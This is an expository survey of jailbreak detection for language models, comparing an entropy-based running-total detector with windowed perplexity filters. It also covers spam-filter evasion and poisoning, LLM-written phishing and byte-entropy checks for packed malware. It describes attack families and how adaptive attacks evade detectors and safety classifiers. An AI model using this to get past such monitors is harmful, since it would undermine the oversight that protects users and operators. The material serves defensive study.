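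CUSUM also has nothing to accumulate if an attack never shifts the measurements. When Pratap and colleagues applied it to the apparent harmfulness of each message in a conversation, it flagged only 12 percent of successful jailbreaks, because the individual messages looked harmless.

### A test with perplexity held equal

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request followed by optimized text. Of these, 200 came from GCG, 200 from AutoDAN, 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST and 200 from AutoDAN-HGA. AdvPrompter uses a language model trained to write attack text, and AutoDAN-HGA recombines promising candidates. They also tested the detector on 1,012 harmless prompts, half from a multilingual collection of questions and half from a collection of varied instructions.

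The researchers matched the harmless prompts in perplexity to the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.51. Some kinds of attack may still have scored differently from harmless text, because the AUROC covers the whole collection. If any GCG strings scored high, other attacks must have scored low enough to offset them.

The matching doesn't limit detectors that use the order of the tokens, so the test can show whether order adds anything.

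The study compared detectors using the F1 score, which weights precision $P$ and recall $R$ equally:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When half the prompts are attacks, flagging every prompt gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Whole-prompt perplexity also scored 0.67 on all six models, so 0.67 is the realistic baseline for the other scores. For each detector, the researchers set the threshold on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, rotating through five splits.

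| Model | Best windowed filter, F1 | New detector, F1 | Best windowed filter, AUROC | New detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The windowed perplexity filter recovered much of the signal that averaging had lost. Its AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.91, which means many fluent attacks contained a surprising stretch even though their overall perplexity was ordinary. On Vicuna 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the best window was a single token, so the filter scored each prompt by its most surprising token.

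The new detector's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. It clearly outperformed the windowed filter on the Llama models, but on Vicuna 7B its F1 was almost the same and its AUROC was lower. On the Vicuna and Qwen models, the standard deviation of its F1 across the five splits was 0.08 to 0.11, which was larger than its average lead. The comparison slightly favored the windowed filter, because the researchers picked its best window size for each model after seeing the test results.

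Alshaalan and Rodrigues also compared the entropy detector with a trained classifier from *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the probabilities of the first few tokens of the model's answer. The entropy detector had an F1 of 0.82 against the classifier's 0.78 on one set of prompts, and 0.98 against 0.90 on attacks that Candogan and colleagues had released. They describe this only as a supporting comparison, since it didn't use the main benchmark.

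### Where the alarms fall

An alarm is more useful if it shows where the attack text is, because the operator could then remove that text and keep the rest of the message. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6 percent of the prompts that triggered the new detector were attacks, and in all of them the alarm came only inside the appended attack text. The other 20.5 percent were harmless prompts.

Of the prompts flagged by windowed filters, only 17 to 46 percent, depending on window size, were attacks in which the filter flagged only the appended text. In another 13 to 38 percent, it also flagged part of the request, often because a window straddled the boundary between the request and the appended text. Harmless prompts made up 34 to 45 percent.

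A running total has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it takes time to grow, so it tends to raise its alarm well after the boundary. In the researchers' plots, the threshold for Llama 2 7B is 43.9, which a text reaches after 44 tokens if each is one spread above the baseline. GCG strings raise the total abruptly, while the more fluent attacks raise it gradually. The published percentages measure where alarms occurred, but not how accurately the last reset marks the start of the attack text. An operator would need to know that before cutting anything out.

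Together, the percentages and the F1 score imply that on Llama 2 7B the detector caught roughly 85 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged about 22 percent of harmless prompts. In a separate test, it caught 84 percent of 724 attacks and wrongly flagged 29 percent of 790 harmless prompts. If attacks made up 4.2 percent of traffic, even a 22 percent false positive rate would mean about six false alarms for every attack caught. A detector with those error rates couldn't reasonably block prompts by itself.

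The new detector was more accurate than the windowed filter when harmless prompts were harder to predict. The researchers repeated the separate test with harmless prompts chosen to have about three times the attacks' perplexity, and set new thresholds. The一windowed filter wrongly flagged 99 percent of harmless prompts, up from 37 percent, while the new detector wrongly flagged 18 percent, down from 29 percent. However, this test left out Finnish and Swahili questions to avoid extreme tokenizer effects, so it excluded some of the harmless text that is hardest for these filters.

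### Accumulation matters more than entropy

The new detector differs from a windowed perplexity filter in two ways. It measures entropy instead of the surprise of the token that actually appears, and it keeps a running total instead of scoring short stretches. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested all four combinations of these choices on Llama 2 7B, with one-token windows. The table gives the F1 scores.

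| Method | Surprise of each token | Entropy at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.699 |

The running total improved F1 by 14 points for surprise and 12 points for entropy. Replacing surprise with entropy lowered the score with or without the running total, by nearly 6 points with it. The best detector in this test used the same quantity as perplexity, the negative log-probability of each token, but added it up in order. Perplexity had failed on the matched prompts because averaging these values discarded useful information.

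The researchers chose entropy for the rest of the study because, they write, it allows a baseline from the system prompt and surprise does not. They tested the four combinations on only one model, so it isn't clear whether surprise would also do better on the others.

Prompt length may explain part of the benefit of accumulation. When entropies fluctuate evenly around the baseline, the running total can drift upward by chance, especially in a long prompt. The highest window score also tends to rise with length, but usually more slowly. The researchers matched harmless prompts to attacks by perplexity, so their lengths may still differ.

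Their tests of the slack are consistent with this concern. A slack of −0.5 adds half a point at every token, so even text exactly at the baseline scores higher the longer it gets. This setting gave the highest F1 on all six models, and raised it on Vicuna 7B from 0.77 to 0.85. A slack of 0.5 has the opposite effect, and lowered F1 to 0.71 on Vicuna 7B and 0.70 on Vicuna 13B, below the windowed filter's 0.77 on both. The negative slack may have helped because the attack prompts were longer than the harmless ones. It may also have helped because ordinary messages have lower entropies than the system prompt, in which case it corrects a baseline that is too high.

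In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) also found that the order of entropies can matter more than their average. They took the model's internal state at each token partway through its processing, converted it into a provisional next-token distribution, and computed that distribution's entropy. They then measured how often the entropy moved in a particular direction from one token to the next.

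About two-thirds of the way through the network, this measure separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.759 on Gemma 7B. In one comparison on the Llama model, average entropy scored only 0.669, while the order-based measure scored 0.971. But entropy tended to fall over the course of a harmful prompt in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma, so a detector that looks only for rises wouldn't necessarily work on these internal predictions.

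The harmful prompts that the study calls jailbreaks were requests from standard test collections, without appended attack strings. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, the AUROC fell to about 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmless prompts tended to look more suspicious than the harmful ones. They conclude that their measure reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. A sequence of entropies contains more information than their average, but it is still a surface statistic.

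### New attacks and informed attackers

A detector's threshold may work on the attacks used to set it but fail on others. To check this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one family of attacks at a time, set the threshold using the remaining families and harmless prompts, and tested it on the family they had left out. They did this with collections of three, four and five families.

With the slack at zero, as in the main experiments, the new detector no longer had an advantage. Its average F1 scores were 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47, compared with 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48 for the best windowed filter, and the two methods had similar AUROCs. The F1 scores are much lower than the earlier ones partly because each test mixed one family of at most 312 attacks with all the harmless prompts, which reduces precision.

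With a slack of −0.5, the new detector led by 2 or 3 points. According to the paper's conclusion, the test on unseen families shows the same trend as the main results, but this is true only with the negative slack. The comparison again somewhat favored the windowed filter, because the researchers chose its best window separately for each unseen family and model. Even so, the test gives little reason to expect the new detector to handle an unfamiliar attack better than a windowed filter.

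None of these tests, in the main experiments or the appendices, included attacks designed to evade the entropy detector's running total. Several attack methods do aim for low perplexity, and some of the GCG strings also targeted Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may try to produce text with smaller entropy shifts, and Nikolenko and colleagues also leave adaptive attacks to future work.

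The new detector, like perplexity filters at first, has therefore not been tested against attacks adapted to it. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted the PRS attack to a bigram filter, its success rate rose from 0 to 82 percent. It is unknown whether adapted attacks would weaken the entropy detector as much. Keeping text fluent, effective and steady in entropy might be much harder than keeping it just fluent and effective, or only slightly harder. Researchers who look for messages hidden in images have repeatedly faced the same uncertainty about new detection statistics.

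The detector's tests covered only attack text appended to the end of a user's message, so they don't show whether it would catch text placed at the beginning or instructions hidden in a document that the model retrieves. The detector needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which a company can compute for its own model but an outside customer often can't obtain. It needs no training, but someone still has to set its threshold using prompts that resemble the expected traffic.

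### Deciding when to call a slower classifier

A detector with many false alarms can still help decide which prompts to check more closely. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used theirs to decide when to call Llama Guard, a language model trained to judge whether a prompt violates a safety policy. Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt on a high-end graphics processor, while the entropy detector adds only a little arithmetic to calculations the chatbot's model already performs.

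In this arrangement, prompts with low entropy scores go straight to the chatbot, and Llama Guard makes the final decision on those with high scores. The researchers tested two versions of Llama Guard on the stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks. The harmless prompts tended to have higher perplexities than the attacks, which put perplexity-based gates at a disadvantage.

At the threshold with the best F1, the entropy gate avoided 22.3 percent of calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 16.7 percent of calls to the second. A stricter gate avoided 42.2 and 33.8 percent with the same F1 to two decimal places. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report the lower pair of figures in their lay summary and the higher pair in their conference poster. With the stricter threshold chosen by the same rule, windowed-perplexity gates avoided 18.2 and 13.5 percent, and whole-prompt perplexity avoided almost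 none.

The first version avoided 7,301 calls to Llama Guard. At roughly half a second each, those calls would have taken about 67 of the 159 minutes needed to check every prompt. The gate still sent nearly 58 percent of prompts to Llama Guard, whereas a perfect gate would have sent only the 4.2 percent that were attacks.

The stricter gate also let more attacks through. Llama Guard's first version caught 85 percent of attacks when it checked every prompt and 82 percent when it checked only those the gate selected, so it missed about 22 more attacks. F1 still rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82, because the gate also prevented about 45 false alarms. An operator who considers a missed attack worse than a false alarm might still prefer to check every prompt.

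A larger problem could come from kinds of attack that the stream didn't contain. All 724 attacks in it had optimized text appended, which is what the entropy detector is designed to detect. The researchers observed that a harmful request without such text has entropies much like those of a harmless one. The gate could therefore send plainly worded harmful requests and role-play jailbreaks straight to the chatbot, even when Llama Guard would have recognized them from their meaning.

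## Spam filters and word frequencies

Email filters have faced adapting opponents for much longer than chatbots have. The first content filters used hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reported that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail. But after six months of adding such rules, he found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch and that stricter filters flagged more legitimate mail. He did better with a program that counted words. Researchers had been applying this method, called naive Bayes, to spam since 1998, and Graham's essay made it popular.

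### Learning from two collections of mail

Graham's filter started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It read their headers, which record the sender and the route, as well as their text. Suppose a word $w$ occurs $b$ times in $n_b$ spam messages and $g$ times in $n_g$ legitimate ones. The filter estimates the probability that a message containing the word is spam as

$$p(w)=\frac{b/n_b}{b/n_b+2g/n_g}$$

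with each of the two fractions capped at 1. Graham doubled the legitimate count because he thought that losing a real email was about ten times worse than receiving spam. He also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave 0.4 to words that the filter had seen too rarely to judge.

For a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

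$$P=\frac{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15}}{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15}+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

Graham's filter flags a message if $P$ exceeds 0.9. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones.

In an invented example, the three words of the message "Cheap loans approved" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.648, and the product of their complements (0.1, 0.1 and 0.2) is 0.002. The score is 0.648 / (0.648 + 0.002), or about 0.997, so the filter flags the message.

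The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, although words in real text depend heavily on one another. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, called it remarkable that such filters work so well despite this error.

Unlike a perplexity filter, Graham's filter models both spam and ordinary mail, so it approximates the likelihood ratio. Gibberish would get an extreme score from a perplexity filter, but Graham's filter counts each gibberish word as slightly innocent because the word wasn't in its training mail.

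### How innocent words offset incriminating ones

Graham's formula is easier to understand as a sum. If $P$ is the probability of spam, $P/(1-P)$ gives the odds, and the logarithm of the odds is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\sum_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Words with a probability above 0.5 add to the total, and words below 0.5 subtract from it. In the example, the odds are 9 × 9 × 4, or 324 to 1. If the message also contains "though" and "tonight", each with a probability of 0.1, each word divides the odds by 9. The odds fall to 4 to 1 and the score to 0.8, so the filter delivers the message. The loan offer is unchanged. The two extra words need not relate to it, because the formula does not account for how words relate to one another.

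The same arithmetic protects legitimate mail. Graham wanted a friend's email to get through even if it contained the word "sex", which had a spam probability of 0.97 in his collection. The innocent words around it made this possible, but such words can also help spam get through. One spam message he examined contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each at 0.99, and still scored only 0.9027 because it also contained words such as "shortest" and "sorry". Another got through because it mentioned several programming languages that he often discussed by email.

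Graham thought spammers would struggle to exploit this deliberately. The words that most strongly mark a person's mail as legitimate are friends' names and the terms of their trade, which are different for each recipient. He received many emails about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so "Lisp" worked almost like a password for getting past his filter. A filter trained on one person's mail would be harder to fool than one shared by millions.

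### From random words to chosen words

Spammers were adding random text to their messages before Bayesian filters became common. Some older filters computed a short code, called a fingerprint, from the contents of each known spam message and blocked later copies with the same code. Yerazunis recounts that spammers could evade these filters by adding a few random words or a gibberish string, which changed the code.

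Random words did much less against filters that counted words. Graham (2003) explained in *So Far, So Good* that most of these words had never occurred in either of his collections and so had almost no effect. Disguised spellings made spam easier to detect. "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 in his filter, but "V1agra" had 0.9998, because almost nobody writes it in a legitimate email.

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two tests he presented in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and the filter delivered only 0.04 percent of the altered messages. In the second, he sent 10,000 messages to one user and received a signal whenever one got through. This revealed a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. He considered the attack impractical, and email programs can block the signal by not loading remote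 images.

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, compared random dictionary words with common English words. They made 1,000 altered copies of one short spam message for each number of added words, and tested them on two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. CRM114 let none through. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", gave these results:

| Words added | Random words: spam | Unsure | Legitimate | Common words: spam | Unsure | Legitimate |
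|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 | 516 | 0 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 22 | 978 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Common words were effective with about a quarter as much added text. Training SpamBayes on the original message helped only a little. With 100 common words added, it still classified 735 of the 1,000 copies as legitimate.

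The success of random words contradicts Graham-Cumming's result. Wittel and Wu suggest that differences in the training mail or in the filters' scoring may explain this. Graham-Cumming also notes the criticism that their test messages had very little header information. Real filters use headers extensively, so the test removed much of the evidence that added words would have had to outweigh.

Also in 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. In their model, the spammer makes the best possible changes to a message, and the filter's designer anticipates those changes and adjusts the filter in advance. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows everything about the original filter but nothing about the adjustment. In a companion paper, *Adversarial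 Learning*, they asked instead how much an attacker could learn about a filter by testing it.

### Lowd and Meek's measurements

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. They tested both on 10,000 later messages to different people, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 10 percent of legitimate mail. Some of those errors came from users' labeling mistakes.

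They used the filters' word weights to estimate how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through. The table gives the best result for each way of choosing words.

| Words added to the spam | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | No number suffices | No number suffices |
| Common English words | 898 | 845 |
| Words typical of ordinary text but not of spam | 112 | 149 |
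| Words found by testing the filter, quick search | 59 | 20 |
| Words found by testing the filter, thorough search | 29 | 9 |

Random words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. The quick search needed roughly 3,000 to 4,300 test messages, and the thorough one needed more than 60,000. Lowd and Meek thought this much testing was reasonable for a spammer with ten million emails to deliver, but not for one targeting a thousand accounts.

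The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, but it was also easier to defeat for an attacker who could test it. It missed 31 percent less spam when there was no attack, yet nine well-chosen words could disguise a typical spam message. Its accuracy came partly from giving some words very large weights, and a spammer could exploit the words weighted heavily toward legitimate mail. An operator who compared the filters only on ordinary spam would have picked maximum entropy without seeing this risk.

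These were shared filters, so the results don't test Graham's claim that personal filters are harder to fool.

Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words to each spam message, stopping once it got through. This reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63 to 87 percent for the naive Bayes filter and by over 99 percent for the maximum entropy filter. They then retrained both filters on a separate set of 5,000 messages in which the spam contained added words, so the filters stopped treating words that spammers overused as signs of legitimate mail. After retraining, both filters blocked at least as much of the altered spam as they had of the original spam, or at most 0.2 percent less.

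The experiment favored the defender in two ways. The attacker couldn't search for new words after the retraining, and Lowd and Meek used their test results to decide how heavily to weight the new messages. They assume "(and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Yerazunis saw this happen in real mail. A company had licensed a short copyrighted poem to senders who promised to behave well, so filters learned to treat it as a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers copied the poem, and within a week in December 2003 it became a strong sign of spam in one stream of mail. The perplexity filters in earlier sections can't adapt this way because they don't learn what attacks look like.

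### Filters that use word order

A filter that scores phrases should be harder to fool with a list of innocent words, because the list doesn't read like an innocent message. For example, "offers" had a spam probability of 0.96 in Graham's collection. He guessed that "special offers" would score 0.99 while "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", would score 0.1 or less.

Yerazunis tested several such designs on 4,147 messages, in ten different orders, and counted errors on the last 500 messages of each run. A filter that scored single words made 92 errors on those 5,000 messages. The best alternative, which he called Markovian, made 56. It examines combinations of words inside a sliding five-word window and gives longer combinations much more weight. A single word has a weight of 1, a pair 4, three words 16 and all five 256, so one familiar spam phrase can outweigh many single words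 typical of legitimate mail.

Word order may have contributed less than this comparison suggests. A filter that used combinations of nearby words but ignored their order made 71 errors, and a similar one that kept the order made 78. Yerazunis thought that random words inserted by spammers might explain the difference. Most of the benefit may have come from looking at several words together and weighting long combinations heavily.

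CRM114, the filter that let through none of Wittel and Wu's altered messages, checks multi-word patterns as well as single words. This fits the theory that checking phrases makes added words less useful. But Wittel and Wu trained the two filters differently, so their test can't show which difference mattered.

The practical gain was modest. Yerazunis estimated that cutting errors by 40 percent would offset only a few months' growth in spam. Using phrases also doesn't protect against well-written added text. Lowd and Meek expected that spammers could hide innocent words in plausible paragraphs, where they would no longer stand out as a list.

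### Turning retraining against the filter

Frequent retraining creates another weakness because spammers write part of the training data. If spam contains many ordinary words, a filter trained on it may start to treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested an attack on the SpamBayes filter in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages filled with words from online discussion groups. The attack messages were correctly labeled as spam and made up only 1 percent of the training mail, but the filter then misclassified 36 percent of legitimate messages. Most users would probably switch off such a filter and then see all the spam.

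Despite the 1 percent figure, an operator who looked at message sizes would easily notice the attack. Each attack message contained about 90,000 words. When these messages made up 2 percent of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

A second attack was meant to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In a test on only 20 target emails, an attacker who added 300 attack messages to 5,000 ordinary ones and guessed 30 percent of a target's words changed its classification in 60 percent of cases.

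Nelson and colleagues also tested a defense that measures how much each new message would harm the filter before accepting that message for training. It trains small filters with and without the message and compares their errors. The defense rejected every message from the broad attack and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't recognize the targeted attack, whose harm appears only when the target email arrives.

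Another way to poison a filter is to flood it with new spam words, so that each known spam word seems rarer. Graham-Cumming found that it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 more spam messages delivered this way. He concluded in 2006 that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". The later attack by Nelson and colleagues needed far fewer messages, but its purpose was to block good mail rather than deliver spam.

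*Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* (Blosser and Josephsen, 2004) reports that by late 2004 Bayesian filters had lost much of their popularity because of such weaknesses, some real and some imagined.

### Evidence that rewording leaves unchanged

Changing a message's words doesn't change the computer that sent it, the sender's past behavior, the site it links to, or the number of copies sent at once. Filters can use all of this, along with complaints from people who received earlier copies.

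Graham thought in 2003 that headers alone would catch most spam. About 95 percent of the spam he received contained a web address, and he thought links would be the hardest part for spammers to change. His filter missed about 0.3 percent of spam, most of it a neutral sentence and a link. He suggested that users share lists of sites advertised in spam, and reported that another developer was already checking the linked pages in borderline cases, with good results.

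Yerazunis proposed blocking the computers that sent spam. Spammers can falsify most of a message's headers, but the sending computer has to reveal its real network address to receive the replies that delivery requires. To identify these computers, he suggested setting up email addresses that belonged to nobody. Any mail to them had to be spam, so cooperating sites could immediately block the computer that sent it. Blocking had to be fast because spam arrived in bursts. In one case, a spammer reached every account on a small site in under ten seconds. He also reported good preliminary results from letting one person's spam report train the filters of that person's friends.

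Email authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message. A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and attach cryptographic signatures to messages, so a receiving server can detect many forgeries. But a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate its mail correctly, so the receiver still needs a record of how each domain has behaved.

*PiMRef* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that identifies which organization an email's sender claims to represent and checks the claim against a database of known facts. If the sender claims to be a bank but uses an unrelated address, the email fails the check, however well it reads.

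Email security companies make the same argument about text written by language models. Cloudflare's *Dispelling the Generative AI fear* points out that an email written by a model still has a sender reputation, a pattern of past correspondence and other metadata, and still needs the recipient to click a link or pay an invoice. In another post, Cloudflare treats a drop in user reports of missed messages as a sign that its detection has improved. The drawback of relying on user reports is that someone has to receive the spam first.

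It is harder to say how much protection each signal provides. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) cites a detection rate of 99.9 percent for Google's spam models, which also use the company's Safe Browsing service to check for dangerous sites. That rate is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much wording contributes compared with links or senders. Cloudflare sells email protection, and its statements are arguments rather than measurements.

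Attackers can also exploit filters that rely too heavily on the sender's reputation, though this takes more effort than adding words to a message. Yerazunis described spammers who joined respected mailing lists, such as those for university alumni, whose members had set their filters to accept everything from the list. He wrote that even his best filter was no defense against this.

### Spam written by language models

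In 2003, Graham thought that rewriting spam in less incriminating language was the only strategy likely to beat Bayesian filters. He doubted that spammers would do it, because most of them wrote poorly and their software could only insert or misspell words. He observed that rewriting a message automatically "would take AI".

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study of malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The security company conducted it with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The team assumed that people had written nearly all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and used those emails to calibrate detectors of machine-written text. By April 2025, language models had written at least 51 percent of the spam, but only about 14 percent of the emails that impersonated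 a colleague or supplier to trick companies into sending money.

The study covered emails that Barracuda's own systems had detected, so it shows that filters catch a great deal of machine-written spam but not how much they miss. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that machine-written spam was no cause for worry as long as it remained text. The study also found that attackers used language models to polish their English and to produce several versions of the same email. Varying the wording defeats a simple fingerprint, as adding random words once did, but leaves no gibberish for another filter to detect.

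Tests that focus on the text are more worrying. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) used language models to rephrase phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or other information. Gmail's filter missed 11 of 600 original emails, but 41 and 117 in two rephrased sets of the same size. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, missed 24 of the originals and 55 and 135 of the rephrased emails. Both filters still caught more than three-quarters of the harder set.

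*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that its machine-written phishing emails were closer to legitimate mail in meaning and vocabulary than older phishing emails were. The paper concludes from this that they are more likely to evade detection, although similarity alone doesn't prove it.

In the broadest comparison, *SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (2025, revised 2026), Chen, Wu and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors without retraining them. They scored each with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Nine scored lower on machine-written mail than on human-written mail. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The two kinds of mail came from different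 collections, so other differences between the collections may explain part of the drop.

Chen and colleagues controlled for this in a second test, in which they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages using three methods. The choice of method changed detectors' scores greatly, but in different directions. SpamAssassin scored 0.23 on messages altered mainly by replacing words with synonyms and 0.42 on messages that a language model had rewritten more freely. ScamLLM, another detector, scored 0.57 on the first set and 0.01 on the second. A filter's score on one kind of rewriting is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

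The detectors depended heavily on explicit cues. Chen and colleagues compared phishing emails that only SecureNet caught with those that a second detector, PhishingV3, also caught. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the emails that PhishingV3 missed, and requests to log in or submit information were also rarer. Conversational wording made no significant difference.

Legitimate mail is changing as well. In human-written mail, combinations of persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority and scarcity, were consistently more common in phishing than in legitimate messages. In machine-written mail, most of these differences disappeared or reversed, because language models made both kinds of message more persuasive, often the legitimate ones more so. Phishing and legitimate mail can therefore become more alike even if attackers don't try to imitate legitimate mail.

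Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these tests provide little evidence about complete email systems, because the tests lacked the signals available to a working mail provider. PiMRef scored only about 0.08 on both human-written and machine-written mail, probably because a test that focuses on text contains little information for an identity check to use.

Language models have also weakened two of Graham's reasons for optimism. He expected bland, filter-proof spam to attract few buyers, and he thought spammers couldn't know which words were innocent for a particular recipient. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) automatically gathered information about 7,700 participants from the web and used it to write each of them an email. People clicked on these emails almost three times as often as on generic phishing, whether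 a person or a model had written the generic version. The study didn't test filters, but emails that mention someone's work and contacts contain the kind of words that Graham's personal filter would have learned to score as innocent.

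## Packed malware and byte entropy

Some malware scanners count how often each byte value occurs in a file, much as spam filters count words. They do this to detect packing, which hides a program's code from anyone who examines the file without running it. A packed program contains its real code in compressed or encrypted form, plus a short routine that restores the code in memory when the program starts. Developers first used packing to save disk space. Malware authors use it because many antivirus products recognize malicious programs by their code, and a packed file contains little readable code beyond the restoring routine.

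In a large 2020 study, *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues count a program as packed only if its original code is in the file in a form that can't run, and the program later recovers and executes it. Code rewritten to be hard to read doesn't qualify, because it can still run as it is. Nor does a program that a protector translates into an invented instruction set and never translates back.

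### What byte entropy measures

Compression and encryption remove patterns, so the bytes they produce look random. Byte entropy measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values, which is one aspect of how random it looks. It uses the same formula as next-token entropy, with each value's share of the file's bytes in place of the model's probabilities.

A file's byte entropy lies between 0 bits, when every byte is the same, and 8 bits, when all 256 values are equally common. Suppose half of a file's bytes are zeros and the other half are spread evenly over 128 other values. Each zero carries 1 bit, while each of the other values makes up 1/256 of the file and carries 8 bits. The entropy is half of 1 plus half of 8, or 4.5 bits.

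The entropy formula uses only the share of the bytes that each value accounts for. Sorting a program's bytes from lowest to highest would destroy the program without changing its entropy. It also doesn't matter which values are common, so if the frequent byte in the example were 7 instead of zero, the entropy would still be 4.5 bits. A word-frequency filter for text relies on a record of which words are common in ordinary English, but byte entropy uses no record of ordinary programs. It also doesn't reflect what the bytes are for, so a compressed photo and an encrypted virus can both score close to 8.

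Mantovani and colleagues credit Lyda and Hamrock with first using entropy to classify packed malware, in 2007. Lyda and Hamrock's tool, Bintropy, cuts a file into blocks of 256 bytes, skips blocks that are mostly zeros, and computes the entropy of each remaining block. They tested it on 100 ordinary Windows programs, copies packed with three different tools, encrypted copies, and plain text.

| Kind of file | Average entropy in bits | Average of each file's highest block |
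|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.35 | 4.72 |
| Ordinary programs | 5.10 | 6.23 |
| Packed programs | 6.80 | 7.23 |
| Encrypted programs | 7.18 | 7.30 |

The encrypted programs averaged 7.18 bits instead of 8 because the blocks were only 256 bytes long. A block of 256 uniformly random bytes misses about 37 percent of the 256 possible values and repeats others, so its expected entropy is about 7.17 bits. For 2,048 random bytes, the expected entropy is about 7.9 bits. An entropy threshold therefore means little without the block length.

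Bintropy flags a file if the average entropy of its blocks exceeds 6.677 bits and its highest block entropy exceeds 7.199. Lyda and Hamrock expected this rule to miss only 0.005 percent of packed programs. But they took both limits from confidence intervals for the mean across packed files. Individual files vary much more widely than these intervals, which only show how precisely the mean was measured, so many packed files can fall below the limits.

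A recent test suggests that many packed files evade entropy checks. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 81 unpacking tools on about 160,000 Windows files from 2017 to 2026, treating successful unpacking as proof of packing. Bintropy, an entropy-based detector, caught between 10.1 and 25.8 percent of the packed files, depending on its settings.

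### Where to set the threshold and where to look

Most tools and studies use an entropy threshold of 7.0 bits. The scanner Detect It Easy lowered its threshold from 7.0 to 6.5 to catch more evasive files, while pefile, a widely used library, uses 7.4 to reduce false alarms. Li, Ming and colleagues found in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) that developers usually choose these thresholds from experience, without large-scale tests.

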